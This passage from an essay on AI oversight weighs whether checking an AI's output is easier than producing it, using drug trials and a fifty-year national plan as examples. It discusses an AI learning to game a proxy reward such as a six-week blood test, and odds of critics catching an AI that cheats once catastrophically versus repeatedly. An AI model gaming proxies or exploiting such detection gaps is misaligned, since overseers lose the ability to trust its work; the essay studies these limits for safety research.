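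The trial can therefore reveal harms with an unfamiliar cause, provided they are common enough and appear soon enough. If the pill gives one patient in 10,000 a fatal liver disease, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 will get it. A cancer that takes ten years to develop won't show up in a two-year trial. Doctors can partly make up for this by continuing to collect reports after the drug is on sale. They can also ask patients an open question, such as whether anything has changed since they started taking it, which may uncover a problem nobody had listed.

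Some effects fall outside the trial. If the pill passes through patients into rivers and harms fish, neither group's medical records will show it. The claim that the patients are healthier would be true but would leave out something many people care about.

The delay also makes such outcomes hard to use in training because, as Carlsmith notes, they are slow to collect and often scarce. A developer in a hurry might instead reward the system for the results of a blood test taken after six weeks. The system could then learn to design pills that improve the test results, and the developer would have made the same mistake as someone who scores a farm by its harvest alone.

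### A plan for fifty years

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan covering schools, taxes, immigration and research that will keep the country prosperous and free for fifty years. Ministers can check that the plan is legal and affordable, and they can track employment and life expectancy each year. They can also ask whether anyone will go hungry in 2076, the kind of question narrow elicitation allows. But they would need an honest reporter to answer it, and they couldn't confirm the answer until then.

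The country can't be split at random into a group that follows the plan and a group that doesn't, so if things go badly, it may be hard to tell whether the plan was to blame or something else, such as a war or a drought. Wentworth describes a similar difficulty in a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product. If the product fails, a worker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether his own part was at fault. Leike was optimistic about checking, but he was unsure whether people have a good way to recognise sound economic policy.

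A formal proof wouldn't help much either. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions. A proof that a fifty-year plan is good for a country would have the same weakness, because "good for a country", unlike "even number", has no exact definition.

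The plan may also change the people who will judge it. Children educated under it will decide in 2076 whether it succeeded, and their schools may have taught them to like the result. Christiano's view here is close to the pessimists'. He writes that a bad action may have no consequences people can recognise for many years, and that by then the world may be too complicated for them to tell whether those consequences are good or bad. He thinks AI systems would need to understand people's preferences about such subtle harms, because competition would otherwise lead to a bad outcome.

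A criterion in ordinary words can still rule out a plan that openly leads to famine or dictatorship, which is very valuable. To judge anything subtler, ministers have only the arguments for and against the plan.

### Where the two sides part

Wentworth accepts that some important properties are easy to check, and Christiano accepts that some terrible plans are hard to check. Both could also accept that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. They disagree about what an overseer should conclude when capable critics have examined a plan and none has raised an objection she can confirm.

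An optimist would see this as good evidence that the plan is acceptable, because the critics are as capable as the system that wrote the plan, they earn rewards for finding faults, and people in most fields can recognise a fault when they see it. A pessimist would see it as weak evidence, because the overseer decided what counted as an objection when she trained the critics. If she doesn't know that something matters, the critics may learn to ignore it.

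How much this matters depends on what happens when the critics miss something. In the exchange under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one side argued that hardly anyone would feel competent to review scientific papers if the penalty for overlooking an error were death. The other side answered that nobody would dare to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is enough. A meaningful chance is enough for repeated small offences. If an AI system cheats on twenty tasks and critics have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, there is an 88% chance that they will catch at least one. But if a single undetected act would be catastrophic, the same critics have a 90% chance of missing it.

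Researchers could test part of the disagreement by collecting flaws in programs, proofs and scientific papers, explaining each one to a competent person, and measuring how long she takes to confirm it. If that usually takes minutes, the optimists have a strong case, at least in those fields. If it often takes weeks, even very good critics won't be much help. But the researchers need some other way of knowing that each flaw is real, such as a program that crashes or an experiment that fails. They have no such check for a fifty-year plan, the kind of case where the two sides most need an answer.
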